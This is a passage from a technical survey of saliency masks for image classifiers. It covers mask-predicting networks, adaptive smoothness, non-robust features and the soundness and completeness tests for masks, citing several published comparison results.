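where $\overline{m}$ is the average mask value, $\tilde{x}_{\text{keep}}$ is the image that keeps the marked region, and $\tilde{x}_{\text{remove}}$ is the image without it. One mask therefore has to satisfy the preservation and deletion objectives together. With $\lambda_4=0.3$, it pays to reduce even a small remaining probability. Going from 0.01 to 0.001 halves the last term.

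An ordinary search can remeasure every pixel's effect on the score at each step. The mask-predicting network has no such feedback on a new photograph. To build a scattered artifact like the one in the 50,176-pixel example, it would have to predict from the photograph alone which pixels lower the logit, using the same weights for every photograph. Learning where objects are is much easier. Dabkowski and Gal describe the network as "some sort of a regulariser" for this reason, but they accept that it could still learn adversarial masks in theory.

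Patterns that work on many photographs would be easier to learn than patterns fitted to one. Such patterns exist, since Akhtar and colleagues used a single one to push many images towards the same class. Phang and colleagues warn that a mask-predicting network can learn to perturb a fixed classifier without producing intuitive masks, and their poor results for networks trained only to delete evidence fit this warning. In addition to using a network, Dabkowski and Gal kept the TV penalty and the random replacement. Their network produces masks at a quarter of the image's resolution in each direction and then enlarges them.

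### What a mask-predicting network can hide

A network that has to work for many photographs is also likely to miss evidence that matters in only a few. It would probably still identify the spoon in the "chocolate sauce" photograph, since spoons are common in that class. But it might miss a printed character in the corner of a handful of X-rays, which is the kind of fault an explanation should reveal.

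Dabkowski and Gal's training procedure biases the masks toward labelled objects. At first, their network ignored the requested class and always masked the dominant object. They corrected this by requesting a false class 30% of the time and, in those cases, applying only the penalty on the mask's size, which taught the network to return an empty mask for an absent class such as "Irish setter". The procedure did not check whether the classifier responded to anything in the photograph as an Irish setter. If a classifier mistakes hangers for a crab, a network trained this way may therefore return an empty mask when asked to explain the crab prediction.

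The network that predicts the masks may also influence how they look. For ImageNet, Dabkowski and Gal built it on a ResNet-50 pretrained to classify photographs, and they kept those weights fixed even when the classifier to be explained was AlexNet or GoogLeNet. The localisation error was 36.7% for masks explaining ResNet-50 and 36.9% for those explaining GoogLeNet. The two classifiers may use the same regions, or the shared ResNet-50 may have made their masks alike. AlexNet's masks were larger and had an error of 39.8%, so the choice of classifier does have some influence.

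Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that their network may have its own biases. They also trained one from scratch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and its masks were still easy to interpret. However, training from scratch removes only the bias that comes from pretraining.

Phang and colleagues' experiments suggest that predicting masks is a fairly simple task. Their network uses the inner layers of the classifier it explains. Its localisation error was 48.2% when it used only the first of five groups of layers, which has the finest resolution, and 36.1% when it used only the last two. In a variant where the classifier kept learning, training on ten photographs per class instead of the full training set raised the error by only 0.7 percentage points for the same number of training steps. Presumably the network mostly learns to extract object locations from layers that already represent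 them. If so, the sharp outlines of such masks are not evidence that the classifier relies on the object's exact outline.

### Masks that learn how smooth to be

Brinner and Zarrieß return to optimizing one mask per photograph but let the search choose how smooth each part should be. Every pixel $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and the mask value at pixel $j$ combines the influence of all the pixels around it:

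$$m_j=\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,e^{-d(i,j)^2/\sigma_i}\Big)$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the pixels, and the sigmoid function maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. At the starting width of 1.2, a pixel has 43% of its full influence on a direct neighbour and almost none three pixels away. At a width of 20, it still has 64% at three pixels. An extra term rewards a higher average of $\log\sigma_i$, so the mask tends to be smooth, but unlike an upsampled mask, it can have a sharp boundary where this improves the class score enough.

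This reward does little to prevent isolated dots because it averages over all the pixels. On a mask of 384 by 384 pixels, reducing the width from 20 to 1.2 at 1,000 pixels would increase the objective by only about 0.02. That may be why, for images, Brinner and Zarrieß also needed a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values. With their weight of 10, this penalty would add about 0.14 if those 1,000 pixels stood out completely from their surroundings.

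Like Dabkowski and Gal and iGOS++, they require one mask to satisfy both objectives, which rules out many artifacts. Their comparison on 500 photographs included the 2017 search and a convolutional network, ResNet-101. For the transformer, they also included transition attention maps, which follow information through the attention layers. The table gives the average drop in class probability.

| Method | ResNet-101, keeping marked pixels (lower is better) | ResNet-101, removing them (higher is better) | ViT-B/16, keeping | ViT-B/16, removing |
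|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.196 | 0.612 | 0.139 | 0.596 |
| 2017 search | 0.260 | 0.605 | 0.174 | 0.572 |
| Transition attention maps | – | – | 0.146 | 0.658 |

Brinner and Zarrieß's masks beat the 2017 search on every measure, mostly because they preserved the class better. On the transformer, the attention maps were nearly as good as these masks at preserving the class and clearly better at removing it. Brinner and Zarrieß did not measure artifacts directly, and they ran the 2017 search with its original settings, which Fong and Vedaldi had chosen for a convolutional network.

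Brinner and Zarrieß also needed a different reference for the transformer, so they used a blurred copy of the photograph. Plain black, white or average-coloured images seemed to be uninformative for ResNet-101, but plain backgrounds often seemed to act as evidence for particular classes in ViT-B/16. A method such as FGVis, which uses a plain grey reference, might therefore introduce more evidence on a transformer than on a convolutional network.

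Their masks for ViT-B/16 also depended on which score they optimized. With the softmax probability, the mask for one animal marked only its head and tail, apparently the parts that distinguish its class from similar ones. With a score based mainly on the class's own logit, the mask marked all the parts that supported the class. A mask made of a few small, separate pieces can therefore reasonably show what distinguishes one class from another.

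*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) searches for small additions to a photograph that raise the logit of a false class, with a TV penalty to keep them smooth. The attack succeeds despite this penalty, and on a vision transformer the additions have a distinct grid or checkerboard pattern, visible after tenfold amplification. Transformer masks might show a similar but fainter grid, since a mask has less freedom than an attack.

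## Testing whether a mask shows evidence the model used

Every safeguard so far assumes that adversarial artifacts don't belong in an explanation. Fong and Vedaldi exclude them because they want to describe a network under normal operating conditions, where such patterns almost never occur. But Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues argue in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) that a pattern which looks like an artifact to a person "may be relevant to the net's decision-making". If they are right, a smoothness penalty can remove the correct explanation just because it looks wrong to people.

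### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The best support for this reply comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $\varphi$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

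$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\varphi(x)\big]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker could make to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Suppose a fine texture has a correlation of 0.4 with the label, and a tiny change to any photograph can shift the texture's value by 0.6 in either direction. The worst-case correlation is then −0.2. The texture helps the classifier on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can alter it to mislead the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues call such features useful but non-robust.

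To show that non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph very slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class. They relabelled the photograph with that class, which made the label look wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on the relabelled photographs and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
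|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, target set by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. In the last row, the visible object always points to a wrong class, yet the new network learned a good deal about the right ones. The attack patterns must therefore contain something that also predicts classes in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanation methods which favour tidy results hide features the network relies on. They argue that explanations can be both faithful and meaningful to people only if networks are trained differently.

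Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, reach a similar conclusion without altering any pixel they keep. They start from a complete CIFAR-10 photograph and repeatedly replace one pixel with the average colour, each time choosing the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence least. They stop when 5% of the pixels are left, about 51 of 1,024. A ResNet18 classified 94.76% of these remnants correctly, compared with about 95.2% of complete photographs. Four people who saw such remnants classified 19.2% correctly. When the remaining pixels were chosen at random, the network did no better than guessing.

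The same thing happens with larger photographs. The Inception v3 network needed on average only 9% of an ImageNet photograph to reach at least 90% confidence. For a traffic light, those pixels were in the sky. Carter and colleagues argue that if a network relies on such patterns, a faithful explanation should look like nonsense, and a method that favours sensible-looking regions could mislead people into trusting the network.

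### Quirks of a single network

Some patterns that fool a network are not features of the data, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) propose a way to tell the difference in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They train four more copies of the network from different random starting weights. An attack that also changes the copies' predictions probably uses a feature of the data, while one that affects only the network it was made for exploits a quirk of that network's weights.

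Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. They then built attacks designed to leave the copies' predictions unchanged. Training on those gave 11.3% and 7.8%, so the new network learned almost nothing about real photographs from the patterns.

The quirks were also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes that they had used in training, 95.1% of ordinary attacks still produced the target class. Only 3.9% of the non-transferring attacks did, and 85.7% of them reverted to the original class. This supports moving the masked image around during a search, but only as a defence against patterns of this kind.

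Weak attacks relied on quirks more often. With a limit of 1 brightness level out of 255, 64.3% of successful attacks changed the copies' output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between photographs of the two classes. With a limit of 8 levels, 0.2% did. A faint mask might be more likely to exploit a quirk than a strong one, but Crawford and colleagues tested attacks, not masks. They also expect most patterns to fall between the two types.

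*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features work well in supervised learning, where networks train on labelled images, but are hardly usable for networks trained in other ways. This makes them look more like shortcuts than properties of cats or ships. But a supervised classifier may well rely on shortcuts, and if it does, an explanation of it should show them.

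### Responding to a pattern and having used it

These experiments show that networks respond to patterns people cannot see and that some of these patterns predict the class, but they do not show that a pattern in a mask caused the original prediction. Suppose a network computes the logit for "cat" as twice a value for ear shape plus twice a value for a fine stripe pattern. In one photograph, the ear value is 2 and the stripe value is 0, so the logit is 4. A mask with a grey reference adds marks that push the stripe value to −3, and the logit falls to −2. The stripe pattern contributed nothing to the original prediction, even if it predicts cats across the dataset and every retrained copy of the network responds to it.

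In another photograph, both values are 1, which also gives a logit of 4. A mask that fades the stripes lowers the logit to 2. That mask has removed evidence that the network used, even if it looks scattered. Both sides of the dispute are therefore right about some masks, and we can't tell which kind a mask is from its appearance or the fall in the score. Changing only the suspected feature in an otherwise intact photograph would help. Wagner and colleagues did this when they swapped the colours of school buses.

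Ilyas and colleagues' attacks add patterns, so their results resemble the first photograph more than the second. Carter and colleagues keep 5% of the pixels unaltered, so their images are closer to the second. But they replace the other 95% with a flat colour, which creates a new arrangement of flat and original pixels. Gupta and colleagues warn that the positions of the grey pixels can carry a signal.

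Carter and colleagues answer this by training new networks on the remnants alone. A ResNet18 trained this way classified 94.96% of the test remnants correctly, which they take as proof that the remnants contain real statistical patterns. However, the choice of pixels in each test photograph depended on the class that the first network had predicted, so the new network could learn to infer that prediction from the pixels' positions. Carter and colleagues avoided using the true class to select pixels, but this does little to solve the problem because the prediction matches the true class about 95% of the time.

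Two other results better indicate how much information the pixels themselves contain. Networks trained on randomly chosen pixels reached about 51% accuracy. Random selection cannot encode a prediction, so even a sparse sample holds plenty of real information. A second ResNet18, trained on complete photographs from different starting weights, classified only 25.8% of the first one's remnants correctly, so most of what the first network responded to in them was apparently specific to that network.

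That still doesn't prove that the first network didn't use those patterns, since a network can use evidence that a closely related network does not. Masks that look sensible can also differ between networks. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, masks for a vision transformer and a convolutional network had an average correlation of only about 0.3, far below the agreement between repeated runs on either network. Testing a mask on other networks is therefore a good test of whether a pattern belongs to the data, but not of whether a particular network used it.

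### Completeness and soundness

Gupta and colleagues seek a test that does not depend on how a mask looks. They treat a mask as a proof of the statement "the network gives this image this label" and borrow two requirements from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove a false one. Most evaluations of masks check only whether the marked pixels keep the score high, which is something like completeness. Checking soundness requires using the same method to search for masks that support other labels.

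Let $m_c$ be the mask that a method produces for class $c$, and let $A_c$ be its insertion score for that class on a grey canvas. The two scores compare $A_c$ with the probability $f_c(x)$ for the complete image:

$$\text{completeness}=\min\left\{\frac{\max(A_c,\epsilon_1)}{f_c(x)},\,1\right\},\qquad \text{soundness}=\min\left\{\frac{\max(f_c(x),\epsilon_2)}{A_c},\,1\right\}$$

Completeness is low if the mask fails to support a label to which the network assigns high probability. Soundness is low if the mask makes a label look much more likely than the probability the network assigned to it. The small constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ stop negligible probabilities from dominating the result. For each image, Gupta and colleagues take the worst value over all labels, then average over images.

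They illustrated this with a photograph for which the network assigned a probability of 0.67 to "desk" and 0.13 to "desktop computer". They compared their masks at two TV weights with those of Phang and colleagues, considering only these two labels and setting both constants to zero.

| Mask | Insertion score, "desk" | Insertion score, "desktop computer" | Worst completeness | Worst soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
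| TV weight 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| TV weight 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | below 0.13 | 0.58 | 1 |

Judged by completeness alone, the weaker penalty is best. But its mask for "desktop computer" scores 0.29, more than twice the probability that the network gave that label, so its soundness is only about 0.13/0.29, or 0.44. With the stronger penalty, the score of 0.15 is close to the original 0.13. (The reported soundness of 0.89 is slightly higher than 0.13/0.15 because these inputs are rounded.)

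### Masks for the wrong label

In a more extreme case from CIFAR-10, a network was at least 99% confident that a photograph showed a bird and gave "frog" a probability of at most $10^{-5}$. Gupta and colleagues optimized a mask for "frog" with a TV penalty. Its insertion score for "frog" was about 0.71, even though every pixel it revealed came from the bird photograph. With $\epsilon_2=0.001$, this mask has a soundness of about 0.0014. A similar mask for "cat" on a photograph of a ship had an insertion score of only 0.18.

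The frog mask shows that a pattern can change a class score without having mattered to the original prediction, because the network scored "frog" very low on the complete photograph. The same search could produce this kind of artifact for "bird", and nobody would notice because the "bird" score was already high.

It also shows that a TV penalty doesn't guarantee soundness. In a larger test on 1,600 CIFAR-10 photographs, which considered only the two most probable labels, soundness rose from 0.17 without the penalty to 0.57 with the strongest one, while completeness fell from 0.92 to 0.77.

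Gupta and colleagues then tested the usual safeguards on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, using 1,000 photographs and a ResNet50. Their own method is a preservation search that fills the masked parts with other photographs $\bar{x}$, drawn at random from the training set:

$$\min_m\ \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\Big[-\log f_c\big(m\cdot x+(1-m)\cdot\bar{x}\big)\Big]+\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(m)$$

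The filler usually contains its own object, so the marked pixels have to influence the model's output more than that object does. By default, the mask has 56 by 56 cells and is enlarged by a factor of four, with a TV weight of 0.01.

| Method | Completeness | Soundness | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Full-resolution mask, no upsampling | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
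| TV weight 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Grey filling during the search | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 2017 search | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Removing either safeguard barely improves completeness but makes soundness much worse. Gupta and colleagues initially questioned whether artifacts are a problem at all, but they end up recommending the same two remedies as Fong and Vedaldi, though for a different reason. They prefer smooth masks because these make it harder to support labels that the network rejected, not because they look better.

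The loss in completeness is sometimes larger. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, again for the two most probable labels, adding the TV penalty to a full-resolution mask raised soundness from 0.19 to 0.70 but lowered completeness from 0.97 to 0.76.

Grey filling lowers both scores, which is surprising because the evaluation also uses grey. Perhaps a few pixels are enough to get a high score on plain grey, so the search never properly ranks the rest. That would lower the insertion score, which depends on the whole ranking. Using competing photographs instead of grey may make the search find more of the evidence.

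### A theorem about intervals

Gupta and colleagues also prove that a limit on total variation improves soundness for a linear classifier. The input is a list of $d$ numbers, the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$. A mask keeps some of the numbers and sets the rest to zero. If the search can keep any subset of the numbers, it can support the correct label by keeping those for which $y\,w_i x_i$ is positive, and just as easily support the wrong label by keeping those for which this product is negative.

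Now suppose the mask must be an interval, meaning one unbroken run of inputs. On a line, such a mask has a total variation of at most 2, one jump at each end. The theorem assumes that $w$ and $x$ have length 1, that no single entry is unusually large, and that the inputs are in random order. Let $\gamma$ be the margin, the smallest value of $y\sum_i w_i x_i$ over the dataset. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no interval supports the wrong label if its length is at least a constant times

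$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{d}{\delta}$$

The proof uses the fact that, after shuffling, an interval is a random sample of the inputs. The average contribution in a large sample is close to the overall average, which favours the correct label. The chance that a given interval of length $L$ favours the wrong label shrinks exponentially with $\gamma^2L$. The logarithm of $d$ appears because the search can pick the most misleading of all the intervals.

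For example, suppose 60% of 50,000 inputs support the correct label and 40% oppose it, all equally strongly. A free mask can simply pick 100 opposing inputs. An interval of 100 inputs has about a 2% chance of containing more opposing than supporting inputs, so there are still hundreds of misleading intervals. For intervals of 1,000 inputs, the chance is about one in ten billion, and a search through all of them would almost certainly find no misleading interval. A smoothness constraint therefore also needs a minimum size.

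The theorem is a poor model of photographs because it assumes a random pixel order. In a real image, neighbouring pixels belong to the same object, and a compact region may well support a label that the whole image does not. The theorem also doesn't show that a smooth mask finds the evidence. After shuffling, nearly every sufficiently long interval supports the correct label, so the constraint prevents false proofs, but the position of the chosen interval doesn't show which pixels the model relied on.

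### Weaknesses of soundness

A useless map can easily get a high soundness score. The random map scores 0.69, higher than the 2017 search, because it gives no label much undeserved support. Its low completeness shows that it is useless, so the two scores are meaningful only when read together.

A method can also avoid the test by returning the same mask for every label. Phang and colleagues' network does this because it never receives a label, and Gupta and colleagues call the practice a form of cheating. When Gupta and colleagues reused their own masks across labels, soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall. They suggest also checking completeness for less likely labels to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.01. Methods that reuse one mask do badly on this check.

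More generally, a method's soundness score depends on how well it optimizes masks. A weak optimizer that fails to find the frog mask scores better than a strong one that finds it, although the network is just as easy to fool. Soundness is also only indirect evidence about the mask someone wants to interpret, because it is measured on masks for other labels.

Photographs with several objects cause a different problem. Suppose a network gives a picture of an elephant and a zebra logits of 6 for "elephant" and 3 for "zebra", so the probability of "zebra" is about 0.05. A perfect mask that reveals only the zebra hides the elephant, so the probability of "zebra" could rise to 0.95. If the mask's insertion score is 0.6, its soundness is 0.08, even though it contains no artifact. Gupta and colleagues show that their method can find separate masks for elephants and zebras, but they leave open how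 to extend soundness to such pictures. The desktop computer may be a mild case of the same problem, if revealing it without the desk was enough to raise its probability.

### What other checks miss

Qi and colleagues propose the insertion score as a test for adversarial masks. It works for deletion searches, but a preservation search optimizes something very close to it. In the Imagenette test, the less sound masks scored higher. On ImageNet, removing the TV penalty from Gupta and colleagues' method raised the insertion score from 0.67 to 0.92.

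The deletion score is not a reliable substitute for preservation searches. On ImageNet, it got worse without the TV penalty, from 0.13 to 0.21, but on Imagenette it improved with a weaker penalty, from 0.50 to 0.45. A random map also scored 0.45 on Imagenette.

Another check is to apply the mask with a reference image that was not used to optimize it. Fong and Vedaldi optimized masks using a blur reference, then blurred the masks further and made them binary at 20 thresholds. They applied these masks to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with constant, noise and blur references. The class probability fell quickly with all three as the masks deleted more of the image.

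This is good evidence that the masks were in the right place, since simplifying them destroys any fine pattern. For the same reason, the test cannot show whether the original mask also relied on such a pattern. A mask that covers half the object and disrupts the rest with an artifact could still pass. Blurring would also wipe out a correct mask for something as thin as an insect's leg. The test also doesn't compare the masks with random regions of the same size, and masking those would lower the probability somewhat too.

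*What Pixels Are Enough?* applies a similar check to vision transformers. It keeps the top-ranked 10% of pixels and replaces the rest with estimates based on the surrounding pixels, plus noise. On ViT-B/16, the SEAMS masks retained an average class probability of 74.2%, against 42.8% for iGOS++ and 23.7% for the 2019 smooth masks. The SEAMS maps therefore don't depend entirely on the blurred filling used in their search. But the result also depends on how many pixels a map ranks. Stopping the SEAMS search after 50 steps instead of 500 raised the average to 79.6%, probably because the longer search marks fewer than 10% of the pixels and leaves the order of the others almost arbitrary.

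Dabkowski and Gal avoid replacement content altogether by cropping. They draw the tightest rectangle around the marked region, enlarge it to the network's input size and classify it. If the rectangle covers a share $a$ of the image and the class then has probability $p$, the score is

$$s=\log\big(\max(a,0.05)\big)-\log p$$

and lower is better. A crop that covers 20% of the image with a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39, while the whole image with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11. A crop contains no grey pixels and no faint shading, so a pattern like the frog mask cannot survive in it. On GoogLeNet, Dabkowski and Gal's masks scored 0.318 on average, close to the 0.284 of boxes that people had drawn around the objects.

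Cropping keeps only the mask's outer limits. The rectangle around a few scattered dots on a dog may show the whole dog, and the network will recognise it whether or not the dots mark evidence it used. In the Imagenette test, where lower cropping scores are better, the full-resolution masks scored −1.18 and the default ones −0.90, even though the full-resolution masks had much lower soundness. A plain blob in the centre of every picture scored −0.97. Gupta and colleagues then took corner crops of the photographs so that the objects were no longer centred. The blob's score worsened to 0.46, but nearly all the other methods tied at about −0.25, so the score could no longer separate good masks from bad ones.

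Very small evidence is a problem for cropping too. The formula treats any crop below 5% of the image as if it covered 5%, so narrowing the region further does not by itself improve the score. Enlarging a tiny crop also changes the size and often the proportions of its contents, so a network may fail to recognise a stretched whisker that it used in the original photograph.
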